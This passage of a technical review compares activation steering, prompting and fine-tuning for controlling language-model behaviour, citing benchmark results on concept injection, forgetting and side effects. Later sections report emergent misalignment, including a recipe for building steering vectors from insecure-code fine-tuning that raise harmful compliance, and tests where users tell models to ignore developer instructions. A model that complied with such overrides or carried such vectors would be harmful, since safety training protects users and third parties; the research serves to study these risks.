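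Sun and colleagues report that, at equal performance on other tasks, their method beats the best steering baseline by an average of 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. The edited model runs on standard software with no extra computation but, as with a merged LoRA adapter, the developer can no longer adjust the strength for each request unless they keep the edits separate.

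## Which method best produces the requested behaviour

In most of the comparisons below, a written instruction was the best way to add a topic or trait to a model's replies. The ranking of the other methods varies from test to test, often because researchers trained or tuned them differently.

### AxBench: 500 concepts and three scores

Wu and colleagues released AxBench in January 2025, when most tests of steering covered only a few methods and small tasks. It uses the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models. In each test, the model has to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its reply to an ordinary request. The concepts are automatically written labels of sparse autoencoder features, and each of the two layers tested in each model has its own list of 500.

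The training data for each concept are 72 replies by GPT-4o mini that include the concept and 72 ordinary replies by the Gemma model. Difference-in-means needs both sets, while fine-tuning uses only the first. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the software placed that instruction before the request. For steering, the researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept and kept the best.

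A judge model then gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (*c*), for answering the request (*i*) and for fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$H=\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f}$$

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero. For example, if the user wants a pancake recipe and the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge, a perfect recipe that never mentions the bridge gets 0, 2 and 2. Its overall score is 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33. A reply that covers both the bridge and the pancakes in incomprehensible sentences gets 2, 2 and 0, so it also scores 0 overall. If the sentences are only awkward, the reply gets 2, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 1.5. Mentioning the concept more often therefore can't make up for incomprehensible text.

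| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| SAE features | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

Prompting owes its lead to the larger model, which presumably follows instructions better. On the 2B model, LoReFT did just as well.

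ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, trains a single direction both to recognise a concept and to produce it. They describe it as the only steering method that competes with prompting and fine-tuning, but they count LoReFT as fine-tuning. This report counts LoReFT as steering, and it beat LoRA. The scores in the table divide more clearly by whether a method was trained to produce the example replies. All the methods trained this way scored above 0.5, while the two that were not scored below 0.25.

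The ranking also depended on the layer. At the earlier of the two layers in each model, ReFT-r1 averaged 0.63, about the same as LoRA's 0.62 on the same concepts. At the later layer, ReFT-r1 averaged 0.46 and LoRA 0.61. A direction that detects a concept well may be almost useless for producing it. Linear probes were among the best methods at detecting concepts but scored only 0.098 when used for steering.

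### Better training for the same kind of vector

A plain steering vector, trained to make the 72 example replies more likely, scored 0.026, even lower than the probes. Later in 2025, Wu, Yu and colleagues trained almost the same kind of vector with the same loss and reached an average of 0.65 on the same concepts. They varied the steering strength during training and, on the Gemma 2 models, ran 72 trials to find good settings for each combination of method and loss. A low score for steering may therefore be due more to how the vector was trained than to the limits of steering vectors.

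Their experiment also comes closer than most to separating the effect of the training signal from the effect of the form of the change. They trained vectors, LoRA adapters and LoReFT edits on the same 72 pairs of replies per concept, each pair having one reply with the concept and one without. They compared three ways of training each form: ordinary supervised training, BiPO (which applies the DPO loss in both directions) and their own preference loss, RePS. The Gemma 2 column below shows averages over both models and both layers.

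| Form | Training loss | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | none | 0.89 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| Vector | Supervised | 0.65 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Vector | BiPO | 0.19 | not tested | not tested |
| Vector | RePS | 0.72 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | Supervised | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | BiPO | 0.18 | not tested | not tested |
| LoRA, rank 4 | RePS | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
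| LoReFT, rank 4 | Supervised | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | BiPO | 0.08 | not tested | not tested |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | RePS | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

The scores for Gemma 3 are not comparable with those for Gemma 2, because the Gemma 3 tests used 100 concepts with revised data and allowed replies of up to 768 tokens instead of 128.

The RePS vector scored about four-fifths as high as prompting on every model family and size in the table. LoRA with RePS beat prompting only on the 2B model, where it scored 0.80 to prompting's 0.71. RePS improved on supervised training in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and both exceptions involved LoReFT.

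BiPO did badly in all three forms, so its weakness comes from its training signal rather than from the use of a vector. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that the comparison with the unsteered model hinders BiPO when the desired reply is very unusual, which fits this result. The result doesn't mean that DPO works badly on ordinary preference data, because the model might well have written those replies itself.

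LoRA did better than the vector on the 2B model, but the vector was well ahead on both Gemma 3 models. An adapter is the more flexible change, so it would be odd if a single vector could really do more. Wu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a longer search might have found better settings for LoRA and LoReFT. They also attached the adapters to only four layers, far fewer than Thinking Machines recommends. LoReFT's score fell from 0.71 on one Gemma 3 model to 0.13 on the other, which looks like failed training.

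In May 2026, Heyman and Vandeputte trained the edit to reproduce a prompt's effect on the activations. They report that it compares favourably with prompting on AxBench. This is possible even though the edit learns from prompting, because the researchers can discard prompted replies that lack the trait or make no sense and train only on the rest. If other groups confirm the result, prompting will no longer be clearly the best method on AxBench, although developers will still need a good prompt to produce the training data.

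### Choosing better features

SAE features came last in the AxBench table, but their labels may be part of the problem. Wu and colleagues note that automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this by using human tags to label features of Gemma 2 9B. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag each post with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active in most posts with a given tag and in few posts without it. They dropped features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches.

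On several forums, steering with the features the researchers had selected and relabelled scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. Steering with 100 random features under their original labels scored low, as feature steering had in AxBench. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original labels, so the better labels don't explain the whole improvement.

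Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench and did not train adapters on the new topics, which weakens their comparison with LoRA. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the original concepts, probably because a tag like "baseball" is easier to understand than many automatically generated labels. LoRA would probably have scored higher on the tags for the same reason.

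Their procedure also starts from whichever topics the SAE represents well, while a developer usually starts from a behaviour and has to find a feature for it. AxBench had already tried finding features this way, using the labelled examples for each concept to pick the feature that best recognised it. This raised detection accuracy a lot, but the steering score was 0.157, slightly lower than with the automatic labels.

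The improvement may also come from better tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all features, but the AxBench paper describes choosing a strength for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen searched more thoroughly, testing 20 strengths with 20 replies at each. They still don't recommend SAE steering for products, because they see it as controlled damage to the model, useful mainly for checking what a feature does.

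### Adding a concept is not like removing one

AxBench mostly measures concept injection, which means making a model bring up something it would not otherwise mention. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple and Pompeu Fabra University compared injection with removal in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026). They used base and instruction-tuned versions of SmolLM3 3B and of three Qwen3 models ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

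The researchers compared prompting and a rank-2 LoRA adapter with three steering methods: CAA, Inference-Time Intervention and Linear AcT. To test injection, they chose 60 everyday concepts, such as carrots, golf and the colour green, with 400 training sentences about each. The models responded 1,000 times per concept to short prompts such as "Tell a story". To test removal, the researchers gave the models prompts written to provoke toxic text.

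Prompting and LoRA were better than steering at injecting a concept. Steering could make the base models write about carrots, but it often ruined the text. One steered model kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". In the instruction-tuned models, the text stayed fluent and followed the prompt, but steering barely raised the concept score above that of the unsteered model.

Macocco and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models resistant to steering. This may be true of the three methods with the settings they used, but the RePS vectors worked well on instruction-tuned models. One likely difference is the steering strength. Wu, Yu and colleagues chose it separately for each concept, while the main text of Macocco and colleagues' paper describes a small search for the adapter's settings and none for steering strength. Instruction-tuned models may just need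 stronger steering. The RePS vectors were also trained on complete replies to requests, while the other three methods were trained on isolated sentences.

For toxicity, the ranking was reversed. All three steering methods removed more of it than prompting or LoRA, often by a wide margin. The difference was smaller in the instruction-tuned models, but steering still had some effect there. Macocco and colleagues prompted the models with ten fixed instructions, such as a request to continue the text politely, and acknowledge that more sophisticated prompts might do better. They trained the LoRA adapter for only 30 steps, on 455 toxic prompts with harmless continuations. Toxicity is also the only behaviour they tried to remove.

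Wu, Yu and colleagues found that prompting was also better at suppressing a concept. They rewrote requests so that the model would tend to mention the concept, then tried to prevent this with either an instruction or the RePS vector applied with a negative coefficient. On a scale from 0 to 2, prompting scored 1.26 on Gemma 3 27B and the RePS vector scored 1.03. Prompting also scored higher on every smaller model.

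The RePS vector did better than prompting when users told the model to ignore its instructions. The test used 20 simple rules that a program can check, with the developer's instruction placed before the user's message. The vector scored 0.87 on Gemma 3 12B and 0.73 on the 27B model, while prompting scored 0.43 and 0.28. On the smaller Gemma 2 models, the vector scored higher than prompting at the earlier layer but lower at the later one. Wu, Yu and colleagues think that larger models are easier to attack this way because they are better at following instructions, including the attacker's.

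In another test, the prompt was filled with many examples of a model breaking its rules. On Gemma 3 12B, the vector withstood this much better than an instruction placed before the user's message, and about as well as one placed after it. However, models tended to reveal the instruction when it came after the message.

These results suggest that steering is most advantageous when the prompt conflicts with the developer's wishes. A later message can contradict an instruction, but the software adds the steering vector whatever the user writes. That would explain why steering did well against prompts designed to provoke toxic text. This advantage could also matter for sycophancy, since a user who insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia is pressing the model to ignore any instruction to correct mistakes. However, neither study tested sycophancy, and correcting someone requires giving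 the right answer as well as withholding agreement.

### Why low perplexity does not mean good text

Researchers often check that steering has not ruined a model's text by measuring its perplexity. For a text of *T* tokens, this is:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

The probabilities usually come from a separate model. A perplexity of 4 means that this model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely tokens. Lower values are supposed to indicate better text, but repetitive text can also have low perplexity.

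Macocco and colleagues found zero correlation between perplexity and fluency, as rated by a judge model, across 48 combinations of model and method. In one of their examples, a passage that keeps repeating that carrots are carrots has a perplexity of 4.3, while the short, grammatically perfect question "What is the sound of the carrot?" has one of 50.3. The researchers checked the judge against their own ratings of about 1,200 texts and found substantial agreement on fluency.

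A simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. The steered model's sentence about being a carrot has ten words, six of them different, for a ratio of 0.6. If the model writes the sentence three times, the ratio falls to 0.2. Macocco and colleagues doubt that this measure will be sensitive enough for better steering methods, which may harm text in subtler ways. For current methods, it is still an easy way to detect repetition, the most common failure, whereas a low perplexity alone does not show that steered text is readable.

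### Broad traits and exact words

The ranking also depends on how specific the request is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerEval, a benchmark that sets each goal at three levels of detail. For example, the first level might require the model to express autonomy, the second to do so by presenting decisions as its own choice, and the third to use the word "self-authored".

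The benchmark covers three areas (personality, sentiment and features of language), with eight concepts at each level in each area. Each concept has 70 pairs of training answers and 30 test questions. A judge model rates from 0 to 4 how well each response expresses the concept, how well it answers the question and how fluent it is, and the overall score is again the harmonic mean of these ratings. The table averages the published scores over the three areas and three instruction-tuned models (Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B).

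| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt, instruction only | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Difference-in-means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS vector | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

For broad traits, both kinds of steering vector worked about as well as a plain instruction, and slightly better on Gemma 2 9B. With three examples added to the prompt, prompting did better than steering on average. Difference-in-means, which needs no training, scored 2.79, a much better result than it had in AxBench. Xu and colleagues suggest that AxBench favours prompting because many of its concepts are very specific.

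Steering was only a little worse at the second level but mostly failed at the third. Difference-in-means hardly ever produced the required words, and increasing its strength harmed the text without fixing this. This is probably because a fixed vector applies the same push at every token, while a phrase such as "(i.e.," belongs in only one or two places. A vector strong enough to make the phrase appear there would also disturb all the other tokens. Prompting doesn't have this problem, because the model can attend to the instruction where it is relevant. This fits Heyman and Vandeputte's finding that a prompt changes some tokens' activations a great deal and others hardly at all.

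Xu and colleagues did not include a fine-tuned model, so their experiment can't show whether LoRA would handle exact wording better. For the running example, the experiment suggests that steering could make a model more willing to correct users in general, but a developer who wants every correction to begin with a particular sentence should specify that in the prompt.

### When there are only ten example replies

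Hsu and colleagues compared steering with fine-tuning when very little data is available. They trained LoRA and ReFT on 10 example replies per task. They trained CLAS, which adapts the steering strength to the input, on the same replies and its usual labelled prompts. The tasks included writing code in C++, reasoning step by step and turning negative text positive. The test prompts did not mention the task.

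| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAS | 58.3% | 86.3% | 83.5% | 88.4% |
| LoRA | 62.4% | 78.8% | 82.9% | 77.9% |
| ReFT | 65.1% | 76.8% | 73.7% | 84.9% |
| Fixed coefficient | 52.5% | 64.0% | 74.6% | 75.1% |

The table shows success rates averaged over 10 tasks, with 50 test prompts each. CLAS came first on three of the four models, but its lead over LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B is only three prompts out of 500. On the smallest model, both fine-tuning methods beat it. The table omits an eleventh task, getting the model to answer requests it would normally refuse, because only the two steering methods succeeded at it.

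CLAS had more information than LoRA, although labelling a prompt takes much less work than writing a reply. Hsu and colleagues also limited LoRA to rank 1 and attached it to only one matrix in each layer. Higher ranks did not consistently help, but adapting more matrices might have. LoRA did worse on the 70B model than on the 8B one, which suggests that its settings did not suit the larger model. When data is this scarce, CLAS looks like a good choice for models of about 7 billion parameters or more. The experiment is weaker evidence about which method would suit a developer who has thousands of examples and time to tune an adapter.

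Results on individual tasks help explain why studies disagree about simple steering. Averaged over the four models, a fixed coefficient almost matched CLAS on sentiment (86% against 87.5%) but not on step-by-step reasoning (42% against 76%) or translation (43% against 65%). A fixed vector will therefore look nearly as good as any other method in a study that tests only sentiment or style, but poor in one that tests longer procedures.

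### What these tests leave open about RLHF

In the experiments described here, "fine-tuning" usually means supervised training of a small LoRA adapter. The adapters were trained on 10 to 455 examples. The models were open, and most had fewer than 30 billion parameters. Only AxBench includes full fine-tuning, on one 2B model and 20 concepts. None of these benchmarks includes a model trained for the requested behaviour with a reward model and reinforcement learning.

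Beating supervised LoRA does not show that a method would also beat RLHF. InstructGPT clearly outperformed its supervised version, which showed that learning from comparisons can add a good deal. The benchmark's tasks also favour the simpler methods. A developer can easily write examples of text that "mentions carrots" or "uses the word self-authored", without thousands of human judgements to define either behaviour. RLHF is more useful for qualities such as tact, which a benchmark made of short concept labels hardly tests.

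Prompting works well partly because of earlier training. As Jørgensen and Hansen point out, the instruction-tuned models in AxBench had already learned to follow prompts, which makes prompting a hard baseline to beat. For InstructGPT, much of that training was RLHF. Most of these experiments therefore compare ways of adding one more behaviour to a model that already follows instructions, and don't show whether steering could replace the training that taught it to follow them.

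The reinforcement learning experiment by Sinii and colleagues is the closest test of that question described so far. Steering vectors achieved most of the improvement that full training did, but often fell somewhat short of it. The reward came from a program that checked answers to mathematics problems. With a reward model, a method that can raise the score further may also exploit more of the reward model's mistakes.

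## Side effects on other abilities and on safety

A side effect is an unintended change in behaviour. For example, a model trained to correct users might also get worse at arithmetic (a loss of ability), become colder (a shift in another trait) or start helping people write malware (weaker safety behaviour). An arithmetic test would detect only the first of these, so good scores on standard benchmarks don't show that a method has no side effects.

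### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Training on a new task often makes a model worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured how much forgetting supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each cause. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. They tested the language models for forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming.

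Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning a new skill and keeping old ones. They needed many runs because a lightly trained model learns little and forgets little, so one run per method would not show which method forgets less. As the new skill improved, scores on the old tasks stayed almost flat with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. The drop was steepest when the new skill was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses on the old tasks.

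Their explanation is that reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from replies it has just written. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards replies from another source, which may be very unlike its own. They examined this with a small network that is given a handwritten digit and may name any even digit if it is even, or any odd digit if it is odd.

Suppose the digit is a 4, and the reference model answers "4" 60% of the time, "2" 10% of the time and an odd digit 30% of the time. Reinforcement learning removes the odd answers, which are wrong, and keeps the right ones in proportion. The trained model answers "4" 86% of the time and "2" 14% of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.36 from the reference model. Supervised training on labels that are always "2" also gives perfect accuracy, but the KL divergence is 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong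 rewards and under certain conditions on the model, this kind of reinforcement learning ends at the fully successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from its starting point.

The KL divergence on the new task also predicted how much the small network forgot of another task it had learned. A curve based on it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the changes to weights or activations explained at most 58%. For the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%. (These figures put the reference model first in the KL formula. The order used in RLHF's penalty did almost as well for the small network, at 93%.)

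Supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the labels were the correct answers closest to what the reference model already gave. So reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the answers the model learns to give, not from the algorithm itself. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on its own correct answers, it kept its old abilities about as well as with GRPO. This counts against other researchers' explanation that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it uses wrong answers as well as right ones. SimPO, which trains on a fixed set of good and bad answers, caused about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. DPO may share this weakness, although its reference model could limit the forgetting.

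To reduce sycophancy, a developer could therefore let the model answer the prompts itself and train it on the replies that correct the user, instead of on corrections written by someone else. The evidence for this comes from small models and tasks with checkable answers. RLHF with a learned reward can still weaken some of a model's other abilities, as it did in InstructGPT, an effect known as the "alignment tax".

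### Emergent misalignment

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes work by Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned chat models on programming requests paired with insecure code. The models then behaved in toxic and otherwise harmful ways on general prompts unrelated to programming. The side effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material. The effect apparently depended on the models giving insecure code to users who had not asked for it. Researchers call this broad change after narrow training "emergent misalignment".

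Fine-tuning on other narrow data sets can also cause misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Training fewer weights does not prevent emergent misalignment, even though LoRA tends to cause less forgetting. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which a rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough to cause this misalignment.

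Cao and colleagues also point out that a model with emergent misalignment may still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so refusals need a separate test. Harmless training data can also weaken refusals. Qwen3.5 27B initially refused almost everything on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, but after Cao and colleagues fine-tuned it on secure code, it gave harmful answers to 9.9% of the requests. After training on insecure code, it did so for 19.8%, so about half of that increase might have occurred with any programming data.

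### Early tests of steering

After a demonstration in which turning up one SAE feature made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether the same technique could reduce social bias. According to an online summary, *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*, the test covered 29 features, and a feature for neutrality lowered bias in nine social categories without harming the text. Anthropic found a moderate range of steering strengths with little loss of ability, but some features also changed biases other than the one their label suggested.

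*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes Anthropic's result less favourably, as reducing bias but worsening performance. Its own experiment used an SAE feature to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests. The steered model also refused more harmless requests and did worse on factual recall and reasoning.

Differences in steering strength could account for some of this disagreement. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) argues from theory that the loss of ability grows with the square of the vector's size, so doubling the coefficient would quadruple the loss. Xu and colleagues found that the intended effect grows roughly in proportion to the coefficient at first, so a small coefficient gives the most effect for the ability lost. The 2024 paper's derivation assumes that steering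 one behaviour adds random noise to the others. Fine-tuning does not necessarily add such noise, and the paper concludes that fine-tuning is better at keeping a model helpful.

### Side effects on social behaviour

If steering only added random noise, one might expect its side effects to be spread fairly evenly. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, found that they are not. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with five methods, including CAA and difference-in-means. The aim was to reduce hallucination, bias or refusals, the last as a simulated attack. They then measured what happened to all the other behaviours in a collection of 18 data sets, and summarised the changes in one number, which they call entanglement:

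$$\text{Entanglement}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\big(y_d^{steered}-y_d\big)^2}$$

Here $y_d$ is the model's score on data set *d* before steering, and *n* is the number of data sets outside the target. If three scores change by 0, +10 and −20 percentage points, the entanglement is 12.9 points. An improvement counts as much as a decline of the same size, so entanglement measures how much the other scores changed but not whether they got worse.

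Reasoning scores barely changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as sycophancy and flattering particular brands, and in moral and political judgements. For these, entanglement exceeded 10% in Llama and reached about 5% in the other two models. In the worst case, a social behaviour deteriorated by 76%. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers as much as 28% to the left and Llama's as much as 25% to the right.

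Steering vectors with the same target can also have different side effects. Siu and colleagues steered Llama away from making up facts, using either CAA or a method based on the main direction of variation among activations. The second method also made the model contradict a supplied text less often, while CAA made it do so more often.

Suppressing refusals made models more sycophantic. Developers wouldn't suppress refusals to make a product safer, but the result suggests that refusing a harmful request and disagreeing with a user may rely on some of the same mechanisms. Siu and colleagues did not test adding the refusal vector, because earlier work had found that doing so makes a model refuse everything.

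Their standard procedure already excludes the most disruptive settings by discarding any combination of layer and coefficient that produces an average KL divergence above 0.1 on ordinary requests. When they removed this filter, steering against refusals and hallucination often worked better, but entanglement frequently more than doubled.

Conditional steering applies the vector only when a prompt resembles the ones it is meant for. For refusals, it worked as well as unfiltered steering and had about as few side effects as filtered steering. It did badly on bias because the test prompts looked so much like ordinary requests that it often applied the vector at the wrong time.

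All five methods in this benchmark are steering methods, so it shows that steering has side effects on other traits, but not how large they are compared with those of training or prompting.

### One emotion, four methods

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts, supervised adapters, DPO adapters and steering vectors as ways of giving four models emotions, such as joy and anger, and personality traits, such as agreeableness. The table shows how well Llama 3.1 8B expressed an emotion in open-ended replies with one of the better configurations of each method.

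| Method | Replies with the right emotion | Fluency (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | not applicable | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Steering vector at two middle layers | 74.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

The steering vector and the supervised adapter produced the right emotion about equally often, but the adapter damaged the text less. A stronger intervention, with vectors at every layer, produced the right emotion 92.4% of the time, but fluency fell to 2.4. Supervised fine-tuning did worse when the model had to pick its current emotion from a list, succeeding 46.7% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the vector.

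The researchers then tested the emotional models for truthfulness, safety, fairness and privacy. Steering the model towards joy or anger made it less likely to correct false information in a question, as in the Sydney example. Steering it towards joy also made it easier to talk into answering harmful requests. Prompting the model to be joyful weakened its safety in the same way, so this side effect probably comes from the emotion rather than the method. The rise in sycophancy after warmth training is consistent with this.

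Some effects were harder to predict. Anger made the model more toxic but also better at protecting private information, perhaps because its replies were shorter and it refused more often. Steering towards agreeableness made the model agree more with stereotypes, and fine-tuning for neuroticism made its safety training easier to bypass. Each result concerns a particular trait and method, so together they don't show which method is safest.

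### Steering vectors that cause misalignment

Cao and colleagues tested whether activation steering, like training, can cause emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code with a LoRA adapter, then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 programming requests. They used the average difference between the two sets of activations as a steering vector. They multiplied this vector by 3 and added it to the original model's activations at two to four layers, while the model read the prompt and wrote the first three tokens of its reply.

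The table shows the share of harmful requests that received a coherent, harmful answer. HEx-PHI is another benchmark of such requests, on which only the most harmful answers count towards the rate. Without any intervention, the rates were below 5% for every model.

| Model | StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | StrongREJECT, steered | HEx-PHI, fine-tuned | HEx-PHI, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 11.5% | 18.2% | 21.7% | 27.0% |
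| Qwen3.5 9B | 13.4% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 19.8% | 23.3% | 28.7% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 21.7% | 57.5% | 32.7% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9% | 11.2% | 6.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 34.0% |

Steering produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in every case. A vector made the same way from secure code produced no harmful answers on Qwen3.5 27B, so the effect does not come from adding just any vector made this way.

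Cao and colleagues conclude that misalignment from steering is generally more severe than misalignment from fine-tuning. That conclusion depends on the strength they chose, because their steering vector was three times as large as the average change that fine-tuning had made. In a separate test on Qwen3.5 27B, with the vector added at different layers, the model gave harmful answers to 0.3% of requests at a strength of 1 and 37.4% at a strength of 2.5. At a strength of 5 it gave no harmful answers, because only 4 of its 313 replies were coherent. A developer who measured only the rate of harmful answers could therefore mistake incoherence for safety.

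The figure for Qwen3.5 27B on StrongREJECT is also uncertain. The paper gives 23.3% in its main results but 33.5% for what appears to be the same setting in its test of different layers. That gap is larger than the difference between steering and fine-tuning for this model. For Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and Llama 3.1 8B, the differences between steering and fine-tuning are too large for a discrepancy of this size to explain.

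The steered models put less irrelevant programming content into their harmful answers than the fine-tuned models did. The averaging may explain this, because a fixed vector keeps the changes that training made across all the prompts and loses those that depended on the particular request. If so, the vector kept more of the general harmfulness than of the habit of writing code.

These benchmarks measure compliance with harmful requests, whereas Betley and colleagues focused mainly on open questions. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment closer to the original finding, in which vectors that steered a model towards insecure code also led to harmful answers to unrelated open questions. They also describe work by Xiong and colleagues (2026), who used steering for harmless purposes such as producing output in JSON format. These vectors also made it easier to get past the model's safety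 training. This result may be more worrying in practice, since developers are unlikely to check a formatting vector for safety.

### Repairing and preventing the damage

Steering can partly reverse the misalignment caused by narrow training. In the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, researchers took an honesty vector from the original model and applied it to the misaligned one. Honesty rose from 46.2% to 79.4% or 74.6%, depending on the steering method, compared with 56.3% in the original model. The share of misaligned answers, which the vector did not directly target, fell only from 40.7% to 24.2% or 20.8%.

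More training can also reduce misalignment. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with Gemma 3 4B, a model that accepts images as well as text. After harmful fine-tuning, the model's average misalignment score was 70.7. Another round of fine-tuning on harmless replies lowered the score to 40.8, and steering lowered it by less, but neither method fully restored the model's original behaviour.

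Preventing unwanted traits during fine-tuning may work better. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, describes a method in which the developer adds a vector that steers the model towards the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, then removes it when training ends. Suppose the training examples would move activations 3 units towards sycophancy. If the vector already supplies those 3 units, the model can fit the examples without its weights changing to produce that shift. When the developer removes the vector, the activations return to roughly where they started.

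The paper reports that this prevented unwanted traits with less damage to the model's general abilities than steering against them afterwards. But the developer has to know which trait to guard against, and emergent misalignment came as a surprise. The vector can also be too strong. In the example, a vector that supplied 5 units could lead training to push the weights 2 units the other way.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) also acts during training, by blocking SAE features linked to misalignment. It selects them from the features that fine-tuning changes, using two steering tests. Steering the original model along a feature should make it more misaligned, and steering the misaligned model against that feature should make it less so. A feature that merely happens to be active in harmful replies should fail these tests.

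*Steering Without Side Effects* (2024) instead prepares a model for steering that will come later. Its method, KL-then-steer, trains a rank-128 LoRA adapter while software adds steering vectors to the activations. With $\pi_v$ for the model in training when steered by *v*, and $\pi_{ref}$ for the original model without steering, the training minimises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_v(\cdot\mid x)\parallel\pi_{ref}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

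This resembles the penalty in RLHF, but here it teaches the model to reply normally despite the vector. The vector's strength varies at random between −*c* and *c*. Some batches have no vector, which helps the model keep its abilities when nobody is steering it. Even so, the researchers had difficulty maintaining the model's normal performance.

In theory, a model trained this way might learn to ignore the vector everywhere, including on prompts where the developer wants it to work. The researchers say they did not find this in practice. However, the developer has to train the model before steering it, which removes one of steering's main attractions.

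### Is steering the more specific tool?

Ostermann and colleagues call a method specific if it changes the chosen behaviour with little effect on unrelated ones. They rate all the kinds of steering they consider as specific, and give LoRA a mixed rating. But the evidence they cite for steering is mostly about abilities, such as unchanged scores on general knowledge after steering against sycophancy, and they list side effects on other traits as an open problem.

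It is reasonable to claim that steering does little harm to a model's other abilities, as long as it is not too strong. Siu and colleagues found almost no change in reasoning, even with vectors that greatly altered social behaviour. However, Shenfeld and colleagues found that on-policy reinforcement learning also left old abilities nearly intact, so steering's advantage in preserving abilities is mainly over supervised training on replies unlike the model's own.

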